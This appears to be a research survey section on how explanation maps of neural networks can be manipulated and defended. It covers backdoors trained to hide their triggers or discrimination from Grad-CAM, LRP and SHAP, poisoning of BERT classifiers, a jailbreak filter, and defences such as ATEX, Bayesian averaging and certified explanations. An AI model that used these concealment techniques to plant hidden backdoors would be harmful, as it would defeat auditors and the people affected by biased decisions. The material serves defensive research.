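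Models that classify tabular data can also be altered to mislead. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, trained backdoored networks with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the trigger features. On a dataset of online payments, the trigger was an unusually large payment from a mobile device. The penalty reduced the trigger's integrated-gradients score from 1.2476 to 0.0021, while the backdoor still succeeded every time and overall accuracy did not fall.

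Kumar and Kasyap also emphasise that their networks evaded a detector of manipulated models. This adds little, because the detector also missed every ordinary backdoor in their tests. The detector was designed for a different attack, in which a model detects the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates and gives innocuous outputs for them. In one of Kumar and Kasyap's tests, on data about reoffending, the "trigger" was the defendant's race, so the attack hid discrimination rather than a secret pattern. Heo and colleagues had warned about such hidden discrimination.

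Some recent defences for language models also depend on signals from the suspect model. For example, *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses that model's attention and gradients to find trigger words in the input. An attacker who controls training could try to suppress both signals for those words, much as Kumar and Kasyap suppressed gradients.

### Attacks that need less control over training

All these attacks require control over the training loss, so someone who can only add training examples could not carry them out. Noppel also tested a composite attack that needs less control during training but more access afterwards. To plant an ordinary backdoor, the attacker copies 1% of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies and gives them a wrong label. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an image and changes its other pixels by up to 8 brightness steps to control the map.

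The composite attack produced the chosen label for practically every image. When it was designed to preserve the original Grad-CAM map, the mean squared error was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the trigger alone. It was less effective at hiding the trigger when it was designed to move relevance to the opposite corner. With a threshold of 10% of the maximum relevance, the map covered 39% of the trigger's pixels on average, compared with all of them for an ordinary backdoor and none when the attacker had controlled the training loss. A defence such as SentiNet might therefore still find part of the trigger.

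The attacker also needs the finished network's weights to control the map. When images prepared on one poisoned network were given to another, they still received the wrong label at least 99.8% of the time, but the attacker no longer controlled their maps. Someone who can only poison the training data can therefore force a wrong label, but probably can't hide the trigger from Grad-CAM in this way.

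LIME and SHAP may be easier to mislead through poisoned training data alone. Noppel describes separate work in which such data changed their explanations. LIME explains the network's probabilities, but its users usually check only the predicted labels. The network can therefore assign very different probabilities to LIME's artificial inputs without changing the labels on real inputs.

### Countermeasures

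Using several explanation methods helps if the attacker has prepared for only one. A backdoor trained against Relevance-CAM brought that method's map to within a mean squared error of 0.057 of the target, while the errors for Grad-CAM and the gradient map were 0.581 and 2.310. When Noppel trained a backdoor against all three at once, the errors were at most 0.05. Vardhan and colleagues had failed to manipulate ExAD's five maps together by changing a single image, so an attacker who can change the network's weights seems to have much more freedom. Noppel argues that such an attacker still cannot know which methods the victim will use and probably cannot prepare for all of them.

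Adding random noise to the input did not remove the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack's success rate did not fall until 2.5. Heo and colleagues similarly found that adding noise to the weights did not undo their manipulation. Adversarial training did not prevent it either, and they could still move the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet50 to the frame of the image.

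Two studies differ on how well SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, resists manipulation. Heo and colleagues found that altering its maps convincingly reduced top-5 accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and concluded that averaging makes manipulation much harder. Noppel found that SmoothGrad only slightly weakened a backdoor trained against the plain gradient map. Training the backdoor against SmoothGrad restored the attack, with a 100% success rate for wrong labels and about 90% accuracy on ordinary images. Heo and colleagues trained only against the plain gradient, so their result does not show how well SmoothGrad resists an attacker who trains against it. The two studies also used different networks and datasets.

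A defender could also inspect or change the network itself. Noppel and colleagues noticed that their backdoors altered the weights more than ordinary backdoors did, but a defender can measure this only with access to the original network. In 2024, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag proposed taking the model the attacker has handed over and replacing its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using statistics stored during training, with layers that normalise each channel separately.

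## Making explanations harder to manipulate

Most proposed remedies are meant to make the relevance map more stable, so that a small change to the input changes the map only slightly. Researchers have smoothed the network, trained it to give more stable maps, and averaged maps over several networks or explanation methods. This mainly helps against prediction-preserving attacks and does not address joint attacks.

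### Smoother networks

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues suggested using the ReLU network for predictions but computing the explanation map on a copy with softplus activations and a small $\beta$, to smooth out the bends in the network's level surfaces. Rieger and Hansen object in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) that the map then explains a different network from the one that made the decision.

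Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, moved the smoothing into training, so that one network can provide both the prediction and the map. Their starting point is a simpler bound than the one from 2019. Let $H$ be the matrix of the network's second derivatives, and let $H^*$ be an upper limit on its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The gradient map then changes by at most

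$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x+\delta)\| \le H^* \,\|\delta\| .$$

This bound uses the straight-line distance between the two images and allows the output to change a little. Training can lower $H^*$ in three ways: by penalising large weights (weight decay), by using softplus instead of ReLU, or by penalising the norm of $H$ directly.

Weight decay works because $H^*$ depends on products of the layers' weight norms. In a fully connected network with five layers, reducing every norm by 10% lowers the bound by 47% to 65%. For softplus, the bound is proportional to $\beta$.

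The direct penalty is harder to compute, since the exact matrix needs one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm from random directions $v$ instead:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \big(v^\top \nabla_x g\big)\big\|^2\Big].$$

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) compares these techniques with its own method, but applies the exact version only to three tabular datasets.

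In their main test, Dombrowski and colleagues used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the input range, and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. The maps of the smoothed networks changed less, and combining all three techniques worked best. Shrinking every weight would also shrink the map and could improve the bound without any visible benefit, but correlation ignores overall scale, which suggests the improvement is real. However, random noise is a much milder test than a deliberate attack.

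The bound also applies only to gradient maps. In the earlier example with 20,000 pixels, the attacker moved the z+ relevance of the right half from 50% to 84% even though the second derivatives were zero. Reducing all the weights in that example by the same factor would not help, because the shares of relevance would stay the same. The tests included LRP with the z+ rule, but the theory gives no reason to expect a z+ map to withstand a deliberate attack.

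### Training for a stable map

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, fine-tune a trained network so that its gradient keeps the same direction around each training image. Their method, ATEX, does this by controlling the network's predictions, because comparing explanation maps directly during training would require second derivatives.

For each training image $x$, ATEX computes a gradient map averaged over noisy copies and treats it as a direction in the space of images. It moves a short distance along this direction to a point $x^i$, then sideways, at a right angle to the map, to a point $x^p$. The new network $g$ learns to predict at $x^p$ what the original network $f$ predicted at $x^i$:

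$$J = L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^i} \sum_{x^p} L\big(g(x^p), f(x^i)\big).$$

If steps perpendicular to the explanation map never change the output, the gradient must point along the map. In the ideal case, the network behaves locally like a single neuron, $f(x) = \sigma(\phi^\top x)$, where $\phi$ is the map and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. A small change to the input then cannot alter the ranking of the pixels.

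Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against two attacks that preserve the prediction. One lowers the scores of the 50 most important pixels, and the other draws relevance into a random 5-by-5-pixel square. The table shows results for the first attack on Fashion-MNIST. The baseline is a network with softplus activations but no ATEX training.

| Limit on the change | Accuracy with ATEX | Rank correlation, ATEX | Rank correlation, softplus only | Top pixels kept, ATEX | Top pixels kept, softplus only |
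|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 88.4% | 0.766 | 0.708 | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| 0.04 | 87.8% | 0.715 | 0.622 | 71.7% | 57.4% |
| 0.08 | 87.0% | 0.686 | 0.536 | 70.2% | 48.4% |

ATEX helps most against the larger changes. On MNIST the gains were generally smaller, and in one case the baseline kept 73.2% of the top pixels while ATEX kept 69.9%. Even with ATEX, about 30% of the top pixels on Fashion-MNIST no longer ranked at the top when the largest changes were allowed. The images are small and greyscale, and there are no results for LRP.

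Tang and colleagues also report that adversarial training against the fast gradient sign method worked better on networks first trained with ATEX. They used the same one-step attack for training and testing, so the result provides little evidence about stronger attacks.

### Averaging over networks

A Bayesian neural network is a collection of networks with the same architecture and different weights. Training produces a probability distribution over weights, in which weights that fit the data well are more likely. To classify an image, a program draws networks from this distribution and averages their outputs. Carbone and colleagues average the networks' LRP maps in the same way.

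Training does not fix a network's gradient in directions that lead off the surface of real data, so each network has its own arbitrary gradient there. Carbone and colleagues prove that these off-surface parts average to zero across the networks in a Bayesian neural network, assuming infinitely wide networks, unlimited data, fully converged training and an uninformative prior. In practice, the average covers a limited number of networks. If their off-surface parts were independent, averaging 10 networks would reduce this part to about a third of its usual size, and averaging 100 to about a tenth.

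To measure stability, they counted how many of the most relevant pixels stayed the same after an attack. They attacked 500 test images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 0.2, and computed relevance maps with the epsilon, gamma and z+ rules. In separate tests, they attacked the maps themselves. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the maps from Bayesian networks were considerably more stable than those from ordinary or adversarially trained networks. The improvement on CIFAR-10 was modest, which they attributed to the dataset being too small, given its complexity, to meet the theorem's conditions.

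In Bayesian networks, the relevance map changed more when an attack succeeded than when it failed, whereas in ordinary networks it changed about as much in both cases. A detector based on changes in the map should therefore raise fewer alarms over failed attacks on Bayesian networks. However, Carbone and colleagues attacked the label and the map separately, so it remains unclear whether this link would hold under an attack on both. They also consider Bayesian networks unsuitable for large-scale use at present, because accurate ones are very hard to train on complex data.

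### Averaging over explanation methods

Rieger and Hansen average the explanation maps that different methods produce for a single network. Before averaging, they scale each map so that its scores add up to one.

They justify this with a standard result about averages. Suppose two methods miss a pixel's true score by 3 and −1. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. The averaged score misses by 1, so its squared error is only 1, and the other 4 is the spread between the methods. The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean squared error of the methods, although it may be no smaller than that of the best method, as here. This argument assumes that nobody chooses the errors, so it gives no protection against an attacker who chooses them to push the average in one direction.

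The experiment is more informative because the attacker knows which methods are averaged and in what proportions. Rieger and Hansen averaged LRP, guided backpropagation and the gradient map on a VGG16 network, and attacked 100 ImageNet photographs with the 2019 method, which makes the explanation resemble a chosen target map. The second and third columns of the table show how much the attack raised the correlation with the target map and the overlap of the top 10% of pixels. The last column shows how much relevance remained in a square in the middle of the map, as a share of the original, after a different attack meant to remove it.

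| Map under attack | Rise in correlation | Rise in top-pixel overlap | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14% |

The averaged map is the hardest to manipulate, but the attacker still removes 86% of the relevance from the square. Rieger and Hansen themselves call the average "not completely robust".

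The comparison may also overstate how robust the average is. The copying attack changed the images much less when it targeted the average (a mean squared change of 0.0013) than when it targeted LRP (0.0047). The paper presents this as a further sign of robustness. But the attack on the average may have stopped too early, and an attacker allowed to change the image as much as in the LRP test might do better.

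Averaging the maps from different explanation methods works poorly for a detector, because the attacker only has to make the combined map look normal, and anomalies in the separate maps may cancel out. ExAD avoids this by checking each map separately.

### Removing the off-surface part of the map

Anders and colleagues designed their remedy for networks that an attacker has altered. The attacker controls the part of the explanation map that points away from the data surface, so the remedy removes that part and keeps the part that runs along the surface.

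In the loan example, the weights for gender, income and taxes were (0.9, 0.1, 0) in the original model and (0.9, 400.1, −1000) in the altered one. The only off-surface direction is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing the part of each gradient that points in this direction leaves (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both models, so the manipulation no longer affects the explanation. For the man with an income of 0.5, multiplying by the inputs gives contributions of 0.90, 0.043 and 0.007, and gender again accounts for 95% of the score.

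With images, the defender has to estimate the surface. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 images lie too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder and used the directions in which its output changes most. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they say the same task for ImageNet is challenging and takes a lot of computation.

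They also tested an attacker who knows about the projection and trains the network to change the projected map. On Fashion-MNIST, this attacker had much less success than one who targeted the ordinary map. This fits the theory, since changing the map along the surface would also change the network's outputs on real images.

The protection depends on the defender having clean data to estimate the surface. A customer who buys a finished network may not have the training set, or may have received it from the attacker. The theory also covers only inputs on the surface. An image with a backdoor trigger or an adversarial change probably lies off it, where the altered network's outputs may differ from the original's.

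### Why stable maps leave joint attacks open

Suppose the ideal network in ATEX has two classes and computes $\sigma(\phi^\top x)$ as the probability of "dog". The quickest way to turn "dog" into "cat" is to move the image against the direction $\phi$. The gradient for "cat" is the gradient for "dog" with its sign reversed, so a map that shows only the size of each score looks exactly the same after the attack. Because this map is perfectly stable, any ordinary attack on the label also preserves the explanation.

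Smoothing has a similar gap. The bound on the second derivatives applies to the map for one fixed class, but a successful attack makes the program explain a different class. Averaging over explanation methods might make a joint attack harder, since the attacker has to control a map that is harder to manipulate, but Rieger and Hansen only tested attacks that left the predicted label unchanged.

The researchers who introduced ADV² took the opposite approach and tried to make the map change when the network comes under attack. They call this adversarial interpretation distillation. It applies to RTS, the explanation method that trains a separate network to predict the map. During training, they create a joint attack $\tilde{x}$ on each image $x$ and add the loss

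$$-\,\|R(x) - R(\tilde{x})\|_1 ,$$

which falls as the two maps move apart. Training alternates between this loss and the usual one.

After this training, ADV² no longer produced images whose maps looked normal, while the maps of clean images hardly changed. The maps also reacted more strongly to random noise that made the classifier fail. But the loss rewards any difference between the two maps, whether or not the new map accurately reflects the network. A more sensitive map may also be easier to disturb in an attack that leaves the prediction unchanged. The method also requires an explanation network that can be trained. LRP has no weights of its own, so a defender would have to retrain the classifier instead.

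### Certificates for single pixels

All these remedies have been tested only against particular attacks, which failed or did less damage, and a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify relevance maps one pixel at a time. They reduce the map to two values, 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest. They add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and recompute the two-value map for each. If a pixel gets the same value in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the copies, they certify that value. Otherwise the method abstains.

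The guarantee holds because two similar images produce almost the same collection of noisy copies. If a value appears with probability $\tau$ for one image, then for an image at $\ell_2$ distance $\|\delta\|$ it still appears with probability at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, so within that radius the pixel's most common value cannot change. Since the program estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence and not with certainty.

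The technique works with any explanation method because it needs only the finished maps. Anani and colleagues compared twelve explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. LRP and RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records how the output changes, offered the best balance of the share of pixels certified, how well the map located the object, and how much the marked pixels mattered to the prediction.

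The certified changes are small. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\tau = 0.9$, for example, the radius is 0.32, but an attacker who changes all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 0.031 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of about 12. Certifying that distance with the same $\tau$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 9.4. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this much noise would obscure the picture.

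Anani and colleagues were considering attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. Their certificate does not cover the label, so an attacker may be able to change the label within the certified radius. The certified pixels would then keep their values, and the map would not show that the label had changed.

### A vote over random subsets of words

*EnsembleSHAP* proves that an attacker who changes the label by altering a few words cannot keep all those words off the list of important ones. The proof applies to classifiers that take a vote over random parts of the input. The paper describes itself as the first work to provide such a proof against explanation-preserving attacks.

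For a text of $d$ words, the classifier draws many random subsets of $k$ words. For each subset, it masks all the other words and uses an ordinary language model (the base model) to label the masked text. It then outputs the label with the most votes. The standard setting for text is 1,000 subsets, each keeping 20% of the words. Earlier work used such votes to certify predictions, because a changed word can only affect the subsets that contain it.

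The importance score of word $i$ reuses the same votes. Each subset $z$ that voted for the winning label $\hat{y}$ divides its vote equally among its $k$ words, so

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\Pr\big(i \in z \text{ and } h(z) = \hat{y}\big) = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\big(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid i \in z\big),$$

where $h(z)$ is the base model's label for the subset. The scores add up to the winner's share of the vote. They also rank the words in the same order as Shapley values for that share would, although the numbers differ. Since the votes already exist, computing the scores takes about 0.03 seconds. Applying SHAP or LIME to the whole vote could take a million runs of the base model, with 1,000 altered texts and 1,000 subsets for each.

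### Why the changed words must stand out

For example, a five-word review has ten two-word subsets. Suppose a classifier labels eight of them "positive" and two "negative", and an attacker who may change one word wants a "negative" majority. The attacker needs six "negative" labels, which is four more than the original two, and each word appears in only four subsets. If the original "negative" subsets are words 1 and 2, and words 1 and 3, an attacker who changes word 5 has to turn all four subsets that contain it.

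| Word | "Negative" subsets before | "Negative" subsets after | Score for "negative" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 (changed) | 0 | 4 | 0.20 |

The attacker cannot stop the changed word from coming first. Any successful attack puts that word in four "negative" subsets, while every other word is in at most three, one shared with the changed word and up to two from before the attack.

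The general proof compares the same two quantities. Let $\Delta$ be the winner's lead over the attacker's label before the attack. To close this gap, the attacker must turn at least a share $\Delta/2$ of the subsets, each of which contains a changed word. The changed words' scores for the new label therefore rise by at least $\Delta/(2k)$ in total. An unchanged word gains only from subsets it shares with a changed one, so if the attacker changes $T$ words, its score rises by at most

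$$\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{k}\binom{d-1-T}{k-1}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

For a text of 20 words with subsets of four, one changed word and a lead of 0.3, the changed word gains at least 0.0375 and any other word at most 0.0079. (With a lead above 0.4, changing one word could not alter the label at all.)

The final ranking also depends on the scores before the attack. In the worst case, the attacker picks words that had very low scores for the new label. The certificate accounts for this case and gives the largest number $r$ of changed words guaranteed to appear among the $e$ highest-ranked words. Dividing $r$ by $T$ gives the certified detection rate.

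### Certified detection rates

The certificates use 10,000 subsets and hold with 99% confidence. For text, the certified rate rises when the list of reported words is longer or each subset keeps fewer words, and falls when the attacker can change more words. *EnsembleSHAP* also gives rates for images, using patches of 14 by 14 pixels instead of words. Each subset keeps 5% of the patches, and the explanation reports the top 5%.

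| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | One changed patch | Three changed patches | Five changed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These figures are lower limits that hold against every attack of the stated size, including one designed to hide its patches from the explanation. SentiNet and Februus have no such guarantee. But an attacker's sticker need not line up with the grid, so a sticker the size of one patch can overlap four patches. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also low compared with the 91.9% reached by the small ordinary network in Noppel's backdoor tests.

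### Tests against real attacks

The language-model tests used BERT as the base model and attacks strong enough to make the wrong label win the vote. In the backdoor attack, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training texts so that three copies of the trigger word "cf" in a text produced the wrong label. On IMDb film reviews, the five highest-ranked words included 89.2% of the trigger words (a recall of 0.892), compared with 49.1% for Shapley values. In the other attack, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until the label changed. The table gives the recall for the ten highest-ranked words.

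| Dataset | Backdoor, *EnsembleSHAP* | Backdoor, Shapley | Synonyms, *EnsembleSHAP* | Synonyms, Shapley | Average number of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.842 | 0.864 | 2.5 |
| IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.932 | 0.608 | 0.294 | 0.243 | 14.3 |
| AG News | 0.983 | 0.936 | 0.529 | 0.523 | 11.0 |

The large advantage appears only for the backdoor on IMDb. The Shapley values there explain the base model rather than the vote, and were limited to 1,000 runs. Adding the words of a 200-word review one at a time takes 200 runs, so 1,000 runs cover only about five orderings, which may explain much of the gap. The two methods perform about equally against synonyms. A list of ten words cannot contain all 14 replacements in a typical IMDb review, but at a recall of 0.294, most of the listed words are unchanged ones.

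None of these attacks tried to manipulate the explanation, so the evidence that it resists manipulation is the certificate. The proof holds for any base model, even one with a backdoor, which is unusual among the remedies here. However, it covers changes to existing words, and the trigger in these tests consists of added words.

*EnsembleSHAP* also explains a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. The filter blocks a prompt if the model refuses more than 10% of random subsets of the prompt. In blocked prompts, the ten words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest contained between 29% and 58% of the harmful request, depending on the type of jailbreak, compared with between 28% and 58% for LIME.

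### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of features, each by any amount, such as stickers and replaced words. It guarantees nothing for the standard adversarial image, in which every pixel changes slightly, because every feature then counts as changed.

The explanation lists $e$ words whether or not there has been an attack, so even with a high certified detection rate, a person or another program still has to recognise the suspicious ones. The defender also cannot compute the certificate for a text that may already have been altered, because the calculation starts from the votes on the original. The certified rates describe how well the method would protect a set of clean test inputs.

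Finally, the proof depends on the vote, because an attacker who wants to change the label must change the votes of many subsets, and those same subsets determine the scores. An ordinary network has no such link between its prediction and its LRP map, so a defence like ExAD or Heat and Blur could not use this certificate without replacing its classifier.

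## Does computational simplicity make the defence safer?

Heat and Blur needs much less computation than random-subset voting, which runs a model many times on every input. Brama and Grinshpoun wanted a defence that works on networks already in use, needs no retraining and is fast enough for tasks that require quick decisions. They chose LRP because it is efficient, is conceptually straightforward and "does not require many assumptions and hyperparameters tuning".

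Their argument has five steps:

1. LRP is cheap. The whole defence takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass.
2. LRP has few settings to tune.
3. A defender can therefore add it to a trained network and run it on every input.
4. Simplicity may make the defence more robust.
5. Simplicity leaves room for further defences, such as checking the restored pixels for unusual values or protecting the explanation itself.

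The claim about robustness matters most for security and has the least support. Brama and Grinshpoun say they will discuss it, but the passage that follows is about attacks on explanation methods and does not mention simplicity.

"Simple" can also mean low computation, few settings or ease of analysis, and a method can have one of these without the others. Random-subset voting, for example, is easy to analyse but takes a lot of computation.

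### Running times

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) compares explanation methods on four security systems. Drebin+ and DAMD detect malicious Android apps, Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in program code. The table gives the average time per input in milliseconds on an ordinary server processor.

| System | Gradient | LRP | Integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP |
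|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 8.1 | 8.4 | 110 | 31 | 9,100 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.0078 | 0.0017 | 0.054 | 28 | 430 |
| DAMD | 11 | 13 | 690 | 740 | 4,500 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.76 | 29 | 400 | 30 | 5,000 |

LRP was 13 to 53 times as fast as integrated gradients and at least 170 times as fast as SHAP, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the features that LRP ranked highest lowered the classifiers' scores nearly as quickly as removing those chosen by integrated gradients, which did best overall.

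LIME's apparent tie with LRP on VulDeePecker is misleading because LIME's times exclude creating and classifying 500 altered copies of each input. If a forward pass takes a third as long as a gradient, classifying the copies would add roughly 130 milliseconds. The tiny LRP figure for Mimicus+ is also misleading because it comes from processing the whole dataset as one batch, while a live defence often has to check inputs one at a time.

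LRP has no consistent advantage over the plain gradient, and on VulDeePecker it was 38 times slower. The researchers wrote their own LRP code for that system, so their implementation may explain part of the gap. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) found that the overhead of LRP depends on the implementation but stayed within ten times the original computation.

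A defender also has to consider how much computation a defence adds. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so Heat and Blur needs about four times the computation of classifying an image once. That is little for a defence, but a company that classifies millions of images a day would notice it.

The computing time for integrated gradients grows with the number of steps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports 1.586 milliseconds per step, or about a tenth of a second for 64 steps. That would easily be fast enough for a passport check, but it is too slow for a car that processes 30 camera frames a second and has only 33 milliseconds for each.

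### Running times for transformers

The differences in running time are larger in absolute terms for language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports how long it took to explain one film review with models of seven and eight billion parameters. Gradient times input took 0.63 to 0.80 seconds, and integrated gradients took 6.45 to 9.05 seconds. Two methods that repeatedly alter the input and rerun the model took 17.5 to 47.8 seconds.

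That comparison does not include LRP, but LRP should take about as much computation as gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that a modified version of gradient times input can produce AttnLRP maps. The modified version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier toolbox that applied the LRP rules layer by layer.

LIME is much slower at this scale. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), a language model answered questions using ten retrieved documents, and LIME estimated how much each document contributed. Generating the answer and explanation took 28.7 seconds on average and up to 44.8 seconds. A user might wait that long for an occasional explanation, but it is too slow for a defence that checks every query.

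LRP's computational advantage over methods that alter the input grows with the length of the text. Achtibat and colleagues point out that even an efficient method of that kind needs one forward pass per token, or 1,000 passes for a text of 1,000 tokens. If the program saves memory by recomputing some activations, LRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a text of any length. It still uses more memory than methods that only run the model forward, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Achtibat and colleagues left KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, out of their language-model tests because it required too much computation.

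### How many settings LRP has

The claim about settings is weaker than the claim about speed. LRP users have to choose a rule for each type of layer, and some rules have their own constant. For the epsilon rule, the constant was one thousandth in the comparison of security systems and one billionth in the SmoothLRP experiments. The gamma rule more than doubled the score of an older LRP method on a vision transformer, and Achtibat and colleagues say that adjusting $\gamma$ for such models "remains crucial".

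The best variant also differs between language models, and nobody has yet explained why. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tests whether relevance maps can be used to find the subject that determines a verb's form. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among AttnLRP's two highest-ranked tokens in 88.4% of sentences, against 69.0% for a version of LRP that treats the attention weights as fixed. On GPT2-XL, the other version did better, with 82.3% against 77.9% for AttnLRP. A defender who switches to another model may have to choose the LRP rules again.

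Nor does LRP avoid making assumptions. According to Sarpong and Commey, they lie in its rule for sharing out relevance.

Heat and Blur adds two settings, the cutoff for marking pixels and the width of the blur. Brama and Grinshpoun chose the cutoff by experiment and admit that when the network is unsure of its prediction, the map can be so sparse that the marked pixels no longer outline the object well. They suggest a more sophisticated way of choosing how many pixels to restore, which might improve accuracy but would make the method more complicated.

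Heat and Blur has a practical advantage because it has no parts of its own to train, so a defender can use it on an existing network immediately. ExAD uses 50 detectors for ten classes and, at the same rate, would need 5,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### The cost of an attack

An attacker has to recompute the explanation map at every step of the search, so a map that is faster to compute also makes each step of the attack faster.

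Vardhan and colleagues timed their adaptive attacks on ExAD. The table shows the time per image on a single graphics card, as a range over the three datasets. The times cover only the second stage of the attack, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label.

| Explanation method under attack | Time per image | Steps | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 49–67 s | 1,500 | 0.03–0.04 s |
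| Guided backpropagation | 50–51 s | 1,500 | 0.03 s |
| Pattern attribution | 58–67 s | 1,500 | 0.04 s |
| LRP (z+ rule) | 137–169 s | 1,500 | 0.09–0.11 s |
| Integrated gradients | 484–510 s | 500 | 0.97–1.02 s |

Attacking LRP took about three times as long as attacking guided backpropagation, but the attack on LRP kept the wrong label most often, so a slower attack is not necessarily a more difficult one. The first stage, in which a standard attack produces the wrong label, can take from a few thousandths of a second to a minute and a half, depending on the attack.

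If an hour on such a card costs $1, an attack on LRP costs about four cents. ExAD detected about 90% of these images, so an attacker with a private copy of the system would need about ten attempts to get one past it, assuming each attempt has the same chance. That would take about 25 minutes and cost about 42 cents. Larger images and networks would raise the price, but an attacker can rent more than one card.

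The attacker computes an attack once, while the defender has to compute a map for every input. Suppose finding out how a map depends on the pixels takes twice as long as computing the map. Each step of the attack then takes as long as computing three maps, and 1,500 steps take as long as 4,500 maps. A service that computes one map per input will have done more computation than the attacker once it has checked more than 4,500 inputs. If each map took ten times as long to compute, both sides would need ten times as much computation and the ratio would stay the same. In encryption, by contrast, a slightly longer key adds very little work for the user but multiplies the work of guessing it.

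Reusing an altered image further reduces the computation needed per attack. An attacker who submits the same image from 1,000 accounts uses about 1.5 seconds of computation per account, including the ten attempts. The defender could block exact copies, but would first have to notice that the image was an attack.

Minutes of computation can matter when every input is new. At 139 seconds per frame, the time for LRP on CIFAR-10, an attacker with one card would need almost three days to prepare one minute of video at 30 frames a second, and could not do it live. A printed patch or a backdoor trigger avoids computing each input separately because the same pattern works on many inputs.

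### Easy to attack, easy to test

LRP is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same map. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* measured what share of the most relevant features stayed the same when a method explained an input several times. All of them did for LRP, the gradient and integrated gradients, compared with at most 48% for LIME and at most 44% for SHAP.

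A stable map helps a defender, since a detector could hardly learn what normal maps look like if they changed at random. It also helps an attacker, who can test an image on a private copy of the system and know that it will work on the real one. After small adjustments to the network, LRP maps also change smoothly enough for an attacker to follow their gradient. The main objection to the idea that simplicity makes a defence robust is therefore that whatever makes the map easy to compute and predict helps the attacker as well as the defender.

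Randomness would not solve the problem, because an attacker can average over many random draws and look for an image that works most of the time. The 2019 comparison gave all six of its explanation methods the lowest rating for robustness, from the plain gradient to one that took up to an hour on the largest input. It based the rating on a review of published attacks rather than new tests, and noted that those attacks were designed for images and would need more work for malware, where a careless change can break the program.

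The best reply to the objection is that researchers can test a simple defence properly, because it has fewer parts for them to overlook. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, report that most published defences soon turn out not to work, and attribute this in large part to the difficulty of security evaluation.

An explanation method that needs little computation is also easier to test. At ExAD's speeds on CIFAR-10, attacking 1,000 images with five different weightings of the loss would take one graphics card eight days for LRP and four weeks for integrated gradients. Vardhan and colleagues attacked most explanation methods starting from images made by six standard attacks, but used only one of the six for integrated gradients because of the computation required.

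*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends trying several attacks and counting an image as safe only if all of them fail. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, reporting either attack alone gives 50% robust accuracy, but the correct figure is zero. This advice is easier to follow when each attack takes little compute.

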